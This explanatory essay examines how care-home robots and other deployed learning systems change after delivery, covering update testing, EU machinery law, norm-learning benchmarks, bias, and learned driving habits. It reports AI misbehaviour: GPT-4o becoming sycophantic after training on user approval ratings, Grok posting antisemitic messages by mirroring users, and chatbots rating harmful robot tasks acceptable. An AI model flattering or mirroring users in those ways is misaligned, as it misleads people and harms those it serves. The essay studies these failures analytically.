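The simplest way to limit how a robot changes after delivery is to freeze part of its software, so that learning on site cannot alter it. A maker would normally freeze the safety filter and the speed cap. The maker could also freeze the whole trained model and let staff change only notes and settings, or let the robot learn only a small correction, as in residual learning.

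Freezing a part keeps that part the same, but the robot's behaviour can still change. Suppose a very small model sets the robot's speed in corridors:

speed = 0.8 − 0.4 × drink

The robot's speed in metres per second is 0.8 − 0.4 × drink, where "drink" is 1 when the robot is carrying a drink and 0 otherwise. It therefore travels at 0.8 metres per second without a drink and at 0.4 with tea. Staff at Harbour House find it too fast on laundry rounds, so the maker retrains the model on recordings from a week of laundry rounds at 0.5 metres per second. Training lowers the first weight from 0.8 to 0.5 but leaves the second unchanged, because the recordings contain no drinks. The robot now carries tea at 0.1 metres per second.

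The robot has lost a skill that nobody meant to change, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. If the training had included some old recordings of tea deliveries, it would have produced weights of 0.5 and −0.1, which give the right speed for both jobs. Alternatively, the maker could have frozen both weights and stored a separate setting for laundry rounds. Freezing only the second weight would not have prevented the loss, because that weight never changed.

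It's easy to see what went wrong in a model with two weights, but a vision-language-action model can have billions. Its makers can't tell by inspection which skills an update will damage, so they have to test it.

### Testing an update before accepting it

A test of an update should cover the robot's old tasks as well as the new one, and it should record safety separately from success. A robot can succeed in delivering tea but act unsafely by scraping along a resident's chair on the way. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) is a benchmark for this difference between success and safety. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) also measures how long a robot is exposed to risk, to distinguish a policy that anticipates danger from one that avoids harm by luck.

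Suppose an update completes 300 trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, and the trials are independent, the probability of this result is

(1 − p)^300

A robot that fails 1 percent of the time has a probability of 0.99^300, or about 0.049, of completing 300 trials without a failure. After 300 such trials, engineers can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. As a rule of thumb, the upper bound after n trials without a failure is 3 divided by n. Thirty such trials give a bound of about 10 percent, and 3,000 give about 0.1 percent. A single failure in the 300 trials would raise the bound to about 1.6 percent.

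If a robot makes twenty visits a day, a 1 percent bound on its failure rate allows one failure every five days. That bound is useful for spilled tea but far too weak for broken hips. To show that a robot injures someone on fewer than one visit in a million, the maker would need about three million visits without an injury. No care home could run such a test for every update, which is a good reason to put the most serious physical limits in a frozen filter that engineers can analyse mathematically.

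The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble the robot's later work. If only three of the 300 trials involved a resident with a walking frame, the other 297 provide little evidence about how the robot behaves around such residents. Those three trials, if clean, give a bound of 63 percent. The maker may also have to use staff or volunteers, who are likely to move faster and complain sooner than the frail residents they replace.

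Choosing among several updates also weakens the test evidence. A maker might test twenty candidate updates and release one that completes 300 trials without failure. If each update fails in 1 percent of trials, the chance that at least one of the twenty passes is about 63 percent. The maker can correct for this by testing the chosen update in new trials.

The bound applies only to the policy that was tested. An update changes the policy, so the count of visits restarts from zero. At twenty visits a day, a 300-visit test takes fifteen days, so a robot that changes its weights every night would never complete one on the job. This favours grouping changes into occasional updates and using notes to handle local details in the meantime, although notes can change behaviour too.

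A new setting also invalidates the bound, even if the software stays the same. Three hundred visits without a failure at Elm House don't show how often the robot will fail at Harbour House. *ForesightSafety-VLA* found that changes to the structure or appearance of a scene harmed safety far more than ordinary changes in the wording of instructions. A move to another building changes both. The distance filter's mathematics still holds after the move, but the vision software that supplies the distances may be less accurate under different lighting.

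If an accepted update turns out badly, the maker can roll it back by restoring the previous version, though this can't undo an injury. Rollback works only if the maker has kept everything the previous version needs. For example, if the new version stores the quiet hour in a format the old one can't read, restoring the old weights would fix the tea deliveries, but the robot would also visit during the quiet hour. Someone must also notice the problem. If the robot suddenly delivers tea much more slowly, people will complain within the hour, but they may not if it becomes slightly more abrupt each week.

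### What EU law will require

The European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023), usually called Machinery Regulation 2023/1230, will make several of these practices legal duties. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to the *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026) from Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy. IBF Solutions, a compliance firm, says the original date was 14 January. Until the regulation applies, the older Machinery Directive remains in force.

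The Regulation has special rules for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with some autonomy. Together with its general rules for control systems, they require the following:

- The control system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space.
- The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, and this includes the time when the machine is learning.
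- People must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.
- Software-based safety systems must be able to record data on their safety-related decisions, which the Regulation requires to remain available for a year. A log of safety software versions uploaded after delivery must cover five years.

These rules correspond to limits on actions, frozen safety settings and the ability to intervene. The rules for control systems don't specify a number of trials or a maximum failure rate, so manufacturers decide how much testing an update needs.

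The manufacturer must also include in its risk assessment any hazards it can foresee from the way it intends the machine's behaviour to evolve. The maker of a robot that learns on site therefore has to consider in advance what dangerous things the robot might learn. A later change counts as a "substantial modification" if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, and it calls for significant new protective measures. Whoever makes such a change has to carry out a new conformity assessment, the formal check that a machine meets the requirements. A care home that retrained its robot on its own recordings might have to do this.

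According to the Department for the Economy, products that use machine learning with self-evolving behaviour for a safety function always need third-party testing. A learned detector that stops the robot when it sees a person might well fall into this category, but a learned skill for folding towels probably would not. Writing the distance rule by hand wouldn't necessarily avoid third-party testing, because the rule may depend on a learned detector to find the person.

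In *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery*, the testing firm Intertek (2025) points out that the Regulation gives no explicit technical definition of "self-evolving". The firm argues that the term may cover even a model whose weights never change after delivery, if its training lets it respond flexibly to new inputs. On that reading, freezing a model would not exempt it from the special rules. This interpretation is not official, and Intertek sells testing, so it benefits from a broad one.

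The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, instructs the European Commission to add requirements for high-risk AI systems to the machinery rules. The new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. The amendment does not change the machinery rules' start date of January 2027.

Nearly all of this concerns physical safety. The Regulation defines a hazard as a potential source of injury or damage to health, so learning to bring tea during the quiet hour would rarely count as one. The section on ergonomics comes closest to covering manners. Where relevant, manufacturers must adapt self-evolving machines to respond to people "adequately and appropriately", through words, gestures or movement, and to communicate what they are about to do. The residents of Elm House and Harbour House would not agree on a test of what is appropriate, and the section does not provide one.

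## How well can a robot learn the customs of a new place?

Malle and Scheutz argue in *Learning How to Behave* that human norms form a vast network and depend so much on context that nobody could program them all in advance. Robots therefore need new learning algorithms to acquire and update the norms of the place where they work. A robot must also learn how much each norm matters, because people frown on some actions and strictly forbid others.

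### What a robot can learn from

*A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots* (Malle, Rosen and colleagues, 2020) gives each norm two numbers, one for how strongly people demand it and one for how widely they obey it. The first can range from −1 for the strictest prohibition, through 0 for something optional, to +1 for the strictest duty. A full entry for the quiet hour might list Harbour House as the community, "between two and three in the afternoon, without a good reason" as the context, and "entering a resident's bedroom" as the action, with −0.8 for demand and 95 percent for obedience.

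In their earlier paper on norm competence, Malle and colleagues list four kinds of evidence that could fill in such an entry. A nurse can state the norm, but people rarely put norms into words, and when they do, they leave out much of the context. The robot can also watch what people do, but it needs to consider the consequences of their actions as well to help distinguish norms from habits. At an ice-cream stand, everyone would rather order at once, so people who wait in line are accepting a delay that benefits others.

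The fourth kind of evidence is approval or disapproval, which matters most for prohibitions because the robot sees nothing when people obey them. It would find an empty corridor at half past two, but it might find the same at eleven if everyone were in the garden. A rebuke is much clearer evidence, but somebody has to break the rule first. People also express disapproval less often in communities where nearly everyone complies, and those are the communities where one would most like to train a robot. Praise helps little because people don't praise each other for routine compliance, such as standing in line.

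Malle and colleagues propose that designers give robots a full starting set of legal, moral and social norms, as well as starting values, to keep the robots from experimenting on people. The robots would then revise these norms.

To see what a starting set might contain, the 2020 team showed 80 people pictures of scenes such as a library and a beach. Participants had up to a minute per picture to type what one is supposed to do there (duties) or not allowed to do (prohibitions). For each of eight scenes, the team took the ten most common duties and the ten most common prohibitions. Of the 80 duties, 70 appeared in only one scene, compared with 37 of the 80 prohibitions. Prohibitions therefore seem to carry over better from one kind of place to another, which makes it useful to build them in, since they are also the norms a robot has most trouble learning by observation. Each scene was a different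 kind of place, so the study doesn't show how much norms differ between two care homes.

Malle and colleagues would then refine the starting set through a game in which the software proposes actions for a described situation and people accept or correct them. Later rounds would use a simulated robot in virtual reality, so the robot could make its first mistakes before it met any residents.

### Inferring a rule at a door

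Suppose the robot is trying to work out whether Harbour House has a rule that residents go through a door before staff. Bayes' rule gives the calculation:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the observation if the rule exists ÷ probability if it doesn't)

In this example, staff let a resident go first 95 percent of the time if there is a rule, and 50 percent of the time if there isn't. Each time the robot sees a staff member yield, the odds that there is a rule grow by a factor of 0.95 / 0.50, or 1.9. After five times, they have grown by a factor of 1.9^5, or about 25. If the robot started with odds of 1 to 9, they are now about 25 to 9, a probability of about 73 percent.

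Now a sixth staff member walks through ahead of a resident, and a nurse tells him off. We assume that doing this gets a staff member told off 40 percent of the time if the rule exists and 2 percent of the time if it doesn't.

| Observation | Effect on the odds | Belief that the rule exists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None yet | – | 10% |
| Five staff members yield | × 25 | 73% |
| A sixth goes first | × 0.1 | 22% |
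| A nurse rebukes him | × 20 | 85% |

The single rebuke is nearly as strong evidence for the rule as the five times people yielded. Taken together with the rebuke, the sixth man's failure to yield also supports the rule instead of counting against it.

Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, gave 200 Americans short stories about a diner who leaves his tray on the table and a pedestrian who drops litter. Participants thought a norm less likely after the violation and more likely again if a bystander objected. Bayesian models that included both norms and personal desires correlated with these judgments at between 0.83 and 0.98. Models that included only norms correlated at only 0.38 for the tray story and 0.46 for the litter story.

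Desires matter at the door too, because some people are courteous whatever the rules are. Suppose that, without a rule, half of the staff would yield 95 percent of the time and the other half 5 percent. The average is still 50 percent, so seeing five different people yield still multiplies the odds of a rule by 25. But if the robot sees the same nurse yield five times, she may simply be one of the courteous ones. The probability that she yields all five times is about 77 percent with the rule and 39 percent without it, so the odds only double and the robot's belief that there is a rule rises from 10 to 18 percent. A robot that follows one nurse all morning will therefore learn little about the rules at Harbour House.

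In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) let software agents learn norms from one another in this way. Each agent assumes that the others know the norms for certain and plan their actions to comply, so it doesn't have to work out what everyone else believes. In a care home, this assumption would sometimes be wrong. An agency nurse on her first shift may go through the door first because nobody has told her the rule, and the robot would count this as evidence that there isn't one.

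The door calculation also includes only one candidate rule. The same five cases of people yielding would fit a rule that people with walking frames go first, or that anyone carrying a tray waits. The robot needs a set of candidate rules before it can compare them. Large language models are an obvious source, since they can propose rules in words.

### Fifty rules that nobody could know in advance

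*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) tested how well such models find a rule they can't have encountered before. The paper opens with a new employee and then a robot on a first day at a care home, but the test takes place on a grid of squares. A newcomer enters a café that holds several other characters, each wearing one of three shirt colours. The newcomer has a simple task, such as reaching the counter and then leaving, and at each step it can move one square or wait. Ordinary planning programs control the other characters, at least one of which ignores the local norm.

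The team wrote 50 norms of four types:

- 12 on access, such as leaving only by the left door
- 11 on procedure, such as moving only on even-numbered turns
- 16 on coordination, such as queuing in a zigzag
- 11 on sharing space, such as sitting in the area assigned to one's shirt colour

The norms are deliberately arbitrary, so the newcomer can't recall them from its training data. Nothing physically prevents a violation, but a red cross immediately appears on the offender for one step, visible to everyone. Whether a robot should obey a rule that people sit by group is a separate question.

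The newcomer has 200 steps in which to learn the norm. After each step, the language model controlling it can revise a written hypothesis about the norm. The team then freezes the final version and tests the newcomer three times in the same café and three times in another building, such as a library or a bank. They arrange each test so that the shortest route breaks the norm. A run counts as a joint success only if the newcomer completes the task without breaking the norm.

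| Newcomer | Joint success in the café | Joint success in another building |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| Four small open models | 0–3.3% | 0–4.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Best human result for each norm | 88.0% | 88.0% |

The task itself was easy for the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which reached 95.7 percent of its goals in the café. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol more than doubled its joint success when the team told it the norm, so most of its failures came from not finding it. Opus 5 did best on access norms, at 69.4 percent, and worst on norms about sharing space, at 30.3 percent. Space-sharing norms can depend on who else is present, much as the right way to enter a bedroom at Harbour House depends on whose room it is.

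The human score exaggerates how far the models lag behind people. Fifty participants each tried two norms from a random set of 25, so about four people tried each norm. Li and colleagues kept only the best result for each norm because, as they state, they wanted to confirm that people could solve the puzzles. If each person had an even chance of mastering a norm, at least one of four would master it 94 percent of the time. An average person might do no better than Opus 5.

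### What the models learned from, and what they missed

The models' stated norms became more accurate mostly in the first 50 steps and improved little after that, although violations continued. Accuracy rose most after the newcomer's own violations, less after other characters' violations, and hardly at all after the newcomer saw others comply. Most human participants said they learned from watching others, or equally from watching others and from their own mistakes.

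In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol settled on the false rule that it must not move within six squares of someone from another group. Over the next 56 steps, other characters made 173 such moves without getting a red cross. Every violation in this café is marked with a red cross, so any one of those moves was enough to disprove the rule. The model changed its stated rule only when its own move was penalized.

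The way the team presented the evidence may partly explain this pattern. The prompt described sanctions against the newcomer in words, whereas sanctions against others appeared as red crosses in the image. The model's memory held the last ten steps and up to five older ones that involved sanctions, so evidence of violations could remain after evidence of compliance had dropped out. A robot with a better record of what it had seen people do might learn more from watching them.

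Models also added rules that didn't exist. When Li and colleagues broke Opus 5's final statements into separate rules, 43 percent were spurious. For one norm about queuing, the model correctly described the shape of the queue but added an exit route and several areas to keep out of. Mistakes like these could last a long time in a care home. If a robot that serves tea wrongly concludes that it must never enter the conservatory, residents there won't get any, and the robot will get no evidence of its mistake because nobody will rebuke it for staying out.

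The models were better at telling habits from norms. The team took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had mastered and gave all the other characters an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every move. The model still succeeded every time on six of them. On one of the other two, it took the pauses as evidence of rules about queuing and right of way.

Training on similar puzzles helped only a little. The team trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 norms and tested it on the other 17. The best training combined two exercises, in which the model chose a permitted action and judged whether someone else's move broke the norm. Joint success rose from 0 to 13.7 percent (seven of 51 runs). The model became much better at the exercises, but it still barely revised its stated norm after seeing what others did. A larger model might gain more from the same training.

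Learning from penalties alone produced worse results. Li and colleagues also trained small networks from scratch by reinforcement learning, with a million steps for each norm. Without penalties, the two types of network reached 98 and 100 percent of their goals in the café but mostly broke the norms. With penalties for violations and collisions, they reached only 11 and 16 percent of their goals, and joint success was still no higher than 12.7 percent. They spent more than half of their steps waiting, and waited for the entire run in about a fifth of the runs.

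### From red crosses to raised eyebrows

A real care home would be harder to learn in than *NormGym*, which has one fixed norm at a time and sanctions that are public, immediate and certain. A Harbour House resident who dislikes a visit may say nothing, or may wait until Sunday and tell her daughter. If residents complain about one violation in ten, a robot could break a rule ten times and still have a 35 percent chance of hearing no complaint, so silence would be weak evidence that it was behaving well.

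In other ways a care home would be easier. Most of its customs have reasons, such as letting people rest after lunch, and a model can use general knowledge about people to guess them. The robot can also ask people. Being told the norm would have solved most of the café newcomer's problem, but it had no way to ask.

Subtler reactions do seem less likely to correct a language model's behavior. Jacniacki and Bilski (2026), in *SCENE*, placed six models in simulated group chats whose other members followed a hidden norm, such as answering bad news with dark jokes. When a model broke the norm, it backed down after 80.4 percent of the others' direct rebukes but only 61.4 percent of their mocking replies. A robot may likewise fail to back down when a resident says sarcastically, "Oh, lovely, the robot's here again."

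The chats also give some evidence that strong models can learn from watching. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro broke a norm less often after their first breach if the chat had contained more examples of it beforehand. The correlations were modest (−0.33 and −0.24), and four other models showed none. Some of the effect is probably learning. Easy norms could produce the same pattern, since a model would break them late and seldom, but they should have helped the weaker models too. Copying a style of message may, however, be simpler than working out from other people's movements which door is forbidden.

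### Familiar norms that nobody mentions

Many of a care home's norms are familiar. Staff at both homes expect a helper to put the mop back and to stay out of private rooms, and they wouldn't think to tell a robot this. In *NormAct*, Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026) built 550 simulated scenes, covering 11 everyday tasks, to test whether models follow such norms without a reminder. The planner, a general-purpose model, received a first-person image and an ordinary goal, and chose from a list of actions such as taking an object or speaking to someone. It could reach the goal politely or rudely. For example, it could find a friend's ball by asking first or by walking straight into someone's bedroom.

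The team tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro on every scene with three levels of help. The planner received no reminder, a broad one such as "Please follow traffic rules", or the exact rule.

| Reminder | Complied with the norm | Complied and reached the goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 24.7% | 20.3% |
| Broad | 43.9% | 34.5% |
| Exact rule | 63.8% | 50.6% |

Without a reminder, the planners reached the goal in 67.4 percent of trials, but in nearly half of all trials they broke the norm while doing so. They stayed out of the private bedroom in only one of 150 trials, and they never washed a used plate or returned a shared tool. When they were given the exact rule, their compliance on the bedroom task rose to 71.3 percent.

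Zhao and colleagues had software search a collection of more than 150,000 social norms and add the five best matches to the planner's prompt. Gemini 3 Pro's compliance rose only from 21.6 to 24.5 percent. A written description of the relevant parts of the scene, without the rule, raised it to 67.1 percent, almost as much as the rule itself. The planner had apparently learned the norms but failed to detect what in the image made them relevant. This conclusion is tentative because a few of the descriptions came close to giving the answer. For example, the bedroom description included an instruction to consider whether to enter. The team also didn't check whether the search had found the right norms.

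The team trained a small model to write such cues from the image, and its cues raised compliance to 50.2 percent. This suggests that a hybrid robot could use a separate learned part to detect socially important details and pass them to the planner.

Stating a rule can also make a robot less useful. When the team told planners not to interrupt people who were talking, compliance rose from 68.7 to 92.7 percent, but the share of trials in which they both complied and asked someone for directions fell from 56.0 to 42.7 percent. In half of the trials with the rule, they complied but did not ask for directions. A care-home robot that learns not to disturb people may similarly stop offering them drinks.

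The scenes are synthetic and short, and the team chose norms that don't hold everywhere. Road crossing is partly a matter of law, and not every household expects a guest to wash up. The scores also cover only which actions a planner chose, so it got credit for asking permission in words without having to steer a real robot to the right person.

### Recalling, following and inferring

Recalling a familiar norm, following a stated one and inferring an unknown one are different abilities, and a robot can be good at one and poor at another.

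| Ability | Example at Harbour House | Results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recalling a familiar norm without a reminder | Staying out of a bedroom although the door is open | 24.7% compliance in *NormAct* |
| Following a stated norm | Keeping the quiet hour after a nurse explains it | 63.8% compliance in *NormAct*; 90.7% joint success for GPT-5.6 Sol in *NormGym* |
| Inferring an unknown norm | Working out the quiet hour from what people do and say | 44.0% joint success for GPT-5.6 Sol in *NormGym*; 55.3% for the best model |

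The two benchmarks used different models, tasks and measures, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Within each benchmark, stating the norm improved performance considerably. The planners in *NormAct* still often failed when given the rule, which suggests that following instructions is harder in a furnished room than on a grid. Newer models may do better.

Observers could easily confuse these abilities in a demonstration at a care home. If a robot knocks before entering at Harbour House, it may have learned this from the staff or already known it. *NormGym* avoids the problem by using arbitrary norms, and *LUDIUS* (2026) reverses familiar household rules to test whether models follow the version they are given.

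Recalled norms can also interfere with local ones. Jacniacki and Bilski paired opposite customs to reveal what models do by default. Compliance across the six models averaged 99 percent when a group used first names but only 64 percent when it used titles, and every model had more trouble with titles. A robot with a similar tendency would fit in at Elm House from the first morning, but at Harbour House it would keep calling Mrs Patel "Anita", however often it heard the staff call her "Mrs Patel". A setting for forms of address would easily fix this if someone thought to enter it.

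Staff may struggle to list their own customs. In the 2020 experiments by Malle and colleagues, people typed an average of only four to seven norms per scene in a minute. When the team showed 100 people a series of candidate norms, more than 90 percent recognised the duties that belonged to a scene. Staff might therefore identify more customs from a checklist than from memory. But people also accepted about half of the duties taken from other scenes, perhaps because some of those duties also applied to the scene they were shown.

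At those rates, one person's tick multiplies the odds that a norm exists by about 1.8 (0.92 / 0.50), roughly as much as seeing one person hold a door. Staff who know their own building should be more reliable than strangers looking at photographs. Five of them could go through a checklist in a tea break, while the robot might need days to see five different people at a door with a resident.

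## What do deployed learning systems pick up from people?

A robot that learns from people can also learn things nobody meant to teach it. Suppose that after three months at Harbour House, the robot knocks on bedroom doors and opens them without waiting for an answer. There are several possible reasons. The carers who recorded its training demonstrations may have entered rooms that way. Staff may have rated quick tea rounds more highly, and the maker may have retrained the model on those ratings. A nurse may have told the robot to go straight in to one resident, and the robot may have recorded this as applying to every resident. Or, if the robot updates its own weights during use, it may have learned this from the staff around it.

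How to remove a robot's habit depends on where the habit came from. If it came from the demonstrations, staff can't remove it by deleting notes, and the maker can't remove it by restoring the weights the robot arrived with, because those weights already contain it. Most of the evidence about such habits comes from chatbots and cars, because many people use them and their makers have had to explain some of their failures in public.

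### Text and images from before delivery

In *Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes*, Hundt, Agnew and colleagues (2022) tested whether a simulated robot arm would act on stereotypes. The arm picked up objects and put them in a box on command. Its policy had learned from demonstrations and used a model called CLIP to connect the words of a command with the objects in view. OpenAI had trained CLIP on captioned pictures from the internet, and the arm's makers left CLIP's weights unchanged.

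In each trial, the team put two blocks in front of the arm, each with a passport-style photograph of a different person. The photographs came from a set of 597 people who had stated their own race and sex. The arm then received one of 62 commands, such as "pack the doctor block in the brown box", and could take up to three actions. The photographs did not show who was a doctor, so the arm had no proper basis for choosing either block.

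Over 1.3 million trials, the arm packed blocks with men's faces about 50 percent of the time and blocks with women's faces about 40 percent of the time. The team compared every pair of groups defined by race and sex, and 27 of the 28 differences were statistically significant. The arm's choices also varied with the word used in the command. Relative to the rate for White men, it chose Black men about 10 percent more often for "criminal" than for "person", and Latino men about 10 percent more often for "janitor". It chose women of every group less often for "doctor", and Black and Latina women more often for "homemaker". It left both blocks alone in only a third of trials.

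The arm's weights did not change during the trials, so the cause was already in the software. CLIP is the most likely source, although Hundt and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with a different image model. The lower overall rate for women might partly reflect how well the software recognises their faces, but that would not explain why the word "criminal" changed which block the arm picked up.

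Hundt and colleagues also expect robots that learn on site to pick up and amplify disparities from the people around them. Their experiment doesn't test this prediction, because the arm didn't interact with people or learn anything new.

In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) studied language models that choose a robot's behaviour. They used a method from robotics in which the model gives each available option a probability and the robot takes the most probable one. In one prompt, the options were to stand close to a person, at a moderate distance or far away. The team varied the description of the person (German, blind, elderly and so on) and compared the probabilities. In other prompts, the options were facial expressions, levels of trust or guesses about how dirty someone's room would be.

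The team tested GPT-3.5 and a smaller open model, Mistral 7B. Given six basic emotions to choose from, GPT-3.5 chose a sad face for blind people, paralysed people and amputees, among others, and happiness or surprise for nearly everyone else. Mistral 7B chose sadness for people described as old or elderly, and disgust for Jewish, Muslim, Christian and Iraqi people. A robot that relied on Mistral 7B might greet most people at Harbour House with a sad face.

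One result suggests that these associations came from text. GPT-3.5 predicted that a "Gypsy" person's room would be dirty but not that a "Romani" person's would be, although both words refer to the same people. The prompts differed only in that word, so the model must have learned different associations for each word.

The prompts gave the models no option to decline to answer. The bias affects a robot only if its software passes such descriptions of people to the model. That could easily happen in a care home, where a robot may keep a profile of each resident's age, religion and disabilities.

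In a second experiment, Azeem and colleagues asked four chatbots available in December 2023 to rate 31 harmful tasks as acceptable or unacceptable for a robot. HuggingChat, which ran Llama 2, accepted ten. ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 accepted eight, Google's Gemini three and Microsoft's Copilot one. The only task all four accepted was taking away a person's mobility aid without permission.

The team also counted it as a failure when a chatbot rated a harmful task as feasible. Such a rating is weaker evidence of danger, because a robot with arms can carry off a walking frame. The chatbots filled in a table of ratings and did not control a robot. The team ran each version of the prompt once per chatbot, so small differences between the counts mean little.

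Lindahl (2025), writing for Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, announced the study's journal publication in November 2025, when the chatbots were already two years old. The study is good evidence that a robot can arrive with prejudices nobody intended, but it doesn't show how common such prejudices are in current models.

### Habits from human driving

Some of the software in cars learns from recordings of people driving, so cars are evidence of what physical machines in everyday use pick up from people. However, it is easy to mistake a car's programmed habits for learned ones.

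In 2022 Tesla recalled cars whose driver-assistance software could roll slowly through stop signs. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality* describes the rolling stop as a function that the company had introduced in a software release. According to Consumer Reports, the car could use it only at speeds up to 5.6 mph, when visibility was clear, every road into the junction had a speed limit below 30 mph, and the car had detected no other cars, pedestrians or bicycles. These exact conditions suggest that Tesla wrote the rule by hand, rather than that the cars learned it from the many people who drive this way. The recall covered 53,822 cars, according to the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2022), and Tesla removed the function with another software update.

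A similar habit appeared in 2023, probably for a different reason, when Tesla was demonstrating version 12 of its software, which relied on end-to-end learning. InsideEVs reports that at one junction the car slowed for a stop sign but drove over the painted line without halting. Ashok Elluswamy, who led the software team, said only 0.5 percent of people stop completely at stop signs, according to Tesla's data. Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, said Tesla had trained the system specially to obey the sign because regulators insisted. Tesla's *Article 39* states that the network learns to imitate "high quality and safe driving from humans", and lists the way it learns among the features that make the system incompatible with a United Nations regulation.

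This makes it likely that the network had learned to roll through stop signs from human drivers and that Tesla was trying to train the habit out. However, the observation is of a single incomplete stop, which a car that misjudged its braking could also have made. A firmer conclusion would require comparing networks trained with and without the extra examples.

A simplified calculation shows how hard it is to train out a habit that nearly everyone has. Suppose a network reproduces full and rolling stops in the proportions it finds in its training data. If 0.5 percent of the recorded stops are full ones, it will stop fully at one junction in 200. Engineers can give each full stop a larger weight w in training, so that

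share of full stops = 0.005w / (0.005w + 0.995)

To reach a share of 95 percent, w has to be about 3,800, and the car will still roll through one stop sign in twenty. Real networks don't copy proportions so exactly, but the calculation explains why engineers might prefer a fixed rule for stop signs.

Recording only good drivers wouldn't solve this problem, because a habit shared by 99.5 percent of drivers must be common among the good ones too. Likewise, if the best carers also open the door as they knock, a maker that records only them will still end up with a robot that has the habit.

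The same question of whether a habit was learned or programmed arises with Waymo's driverless taxis. Bindley (2025), in *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, describes cars in San Francisco that had long been cautious but had become pushy. One witness saw two of them zigzag between lanes in a tunnel. A pedestrian noticed a car start to accelerate as soon as he had passed in front of it. Police in nearby San Bruno watched another make an illegal U-turn.

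Chris Ludwick, a product director at Waymo, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive", because overly passive cars disrupt traffic. For example, a car stuck behind a stopped delivery truck will now cross a double yellow line to get past, as a person would. The cars' behavior may therefore reflect the company's aims rather than bad manners picked up from local drivers.

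The company therefore intended at least some of the change. Waymo (2023) called machine learning the backbone of its driving software and mentioned insights from human drivers. Its engineers could have made the cars more assertive by choosing different training examples, changing a reward or writing new rules, and Ludwick's explanation is consistent with any of these. He did not comment on particular violations, so the cause of the U-turn is unknown; the car may have missed the sign. Bindley's article also mentions a rolling stop secondhand, but Waymo says it designs its cars to stop fully.

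The same uncertainty applies to a 2025 inquiry by NHTSA, which asked Tesla about reports of cars going straight from turn-only lanes and turning from through lanes. The cars may have learned this from impatient drivers, or they may have misread the arrows on the road. To show that a car had copied people, an investigator would need to find the habit in the training recordings and then show that removing those recordings made the car do it less often.

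### Approval signals used in retraining

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because the model had become too eager to please. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives OpenAI's explanation.

OpenAI trains such models partly by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals to score each response. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI initially judged that this signal and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

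An example with invented numbers shows how a small change in the signals' weights can change what a model learns. Suppose training combines a score for quality with a score for user approval:

total = (1 − a) × quality + a × approval

An honest answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If a, the weight on approval, is 0.2, the honest answer has the higher weighted average, 0.74 to 0.66, but if a is 0.4, the flattering answer does, 0.72 to 0.68. Training makes flattery more likely once a exceeds one third.

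OpenAI's account shows that user approval was part of the training and that the company thinks it contributed to the model's sycophancy. How much it contributed is less certain, because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI wrote only that each change "may have played a part". OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, more simply blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

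OpenAI's standard evaluations of the new model's behaviour looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured flattery. In a small trial, users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers and released the update.

The trial with users was unlikely to catch the problem because thumbs-up ratings were among its measures. If training has taught a model to earn approval by flattering people, a high approval rating doesn't show that the model behaves well. OpenAI concluded that it should sometimes block a release because of testers' impressions, even when the metrics are good.

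The update reached users on 24 and 25 April. On Sunday the 27th OpenAI changed the model's written instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The model had learned to flatter from the approval of many people, which OpenAI had pooled, rather than from a user in a particular conversation. The flattery reached everyone who used the updated model, including people who had never pressed either button.

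The maker of a care-home robot could easily make the same mistake. A resident recovering from a hip operation may dislike her walking exercises and be grateful to a robot that agrees she can skip them. If the maker retrains the robot on residents' ratings, it will learn to agree more often, and the ratings will improve. A physiotherapist would probably notice the harm to residents before the maker did.

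### Conversation and memory on site

A system can also pick up behaviour from people without changing its weights, because the current conversation and its stored notes affect its next answer. On 8 July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages on the social network X, where users can bring it into public discussions. Willison (2025) reproduces the explanation that Grok's account posted a few days later.

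According to this explanation, xAI traced the problem to three lines in Grok's written instructions by running ablations, tests that remove or change one part of a system to see what difference it makes. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, another told it to reflect the "tone, context and language" of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. With these lines in place, Grok prioritized matching earlier posts in a discussion, even when those posts contained hate speech.

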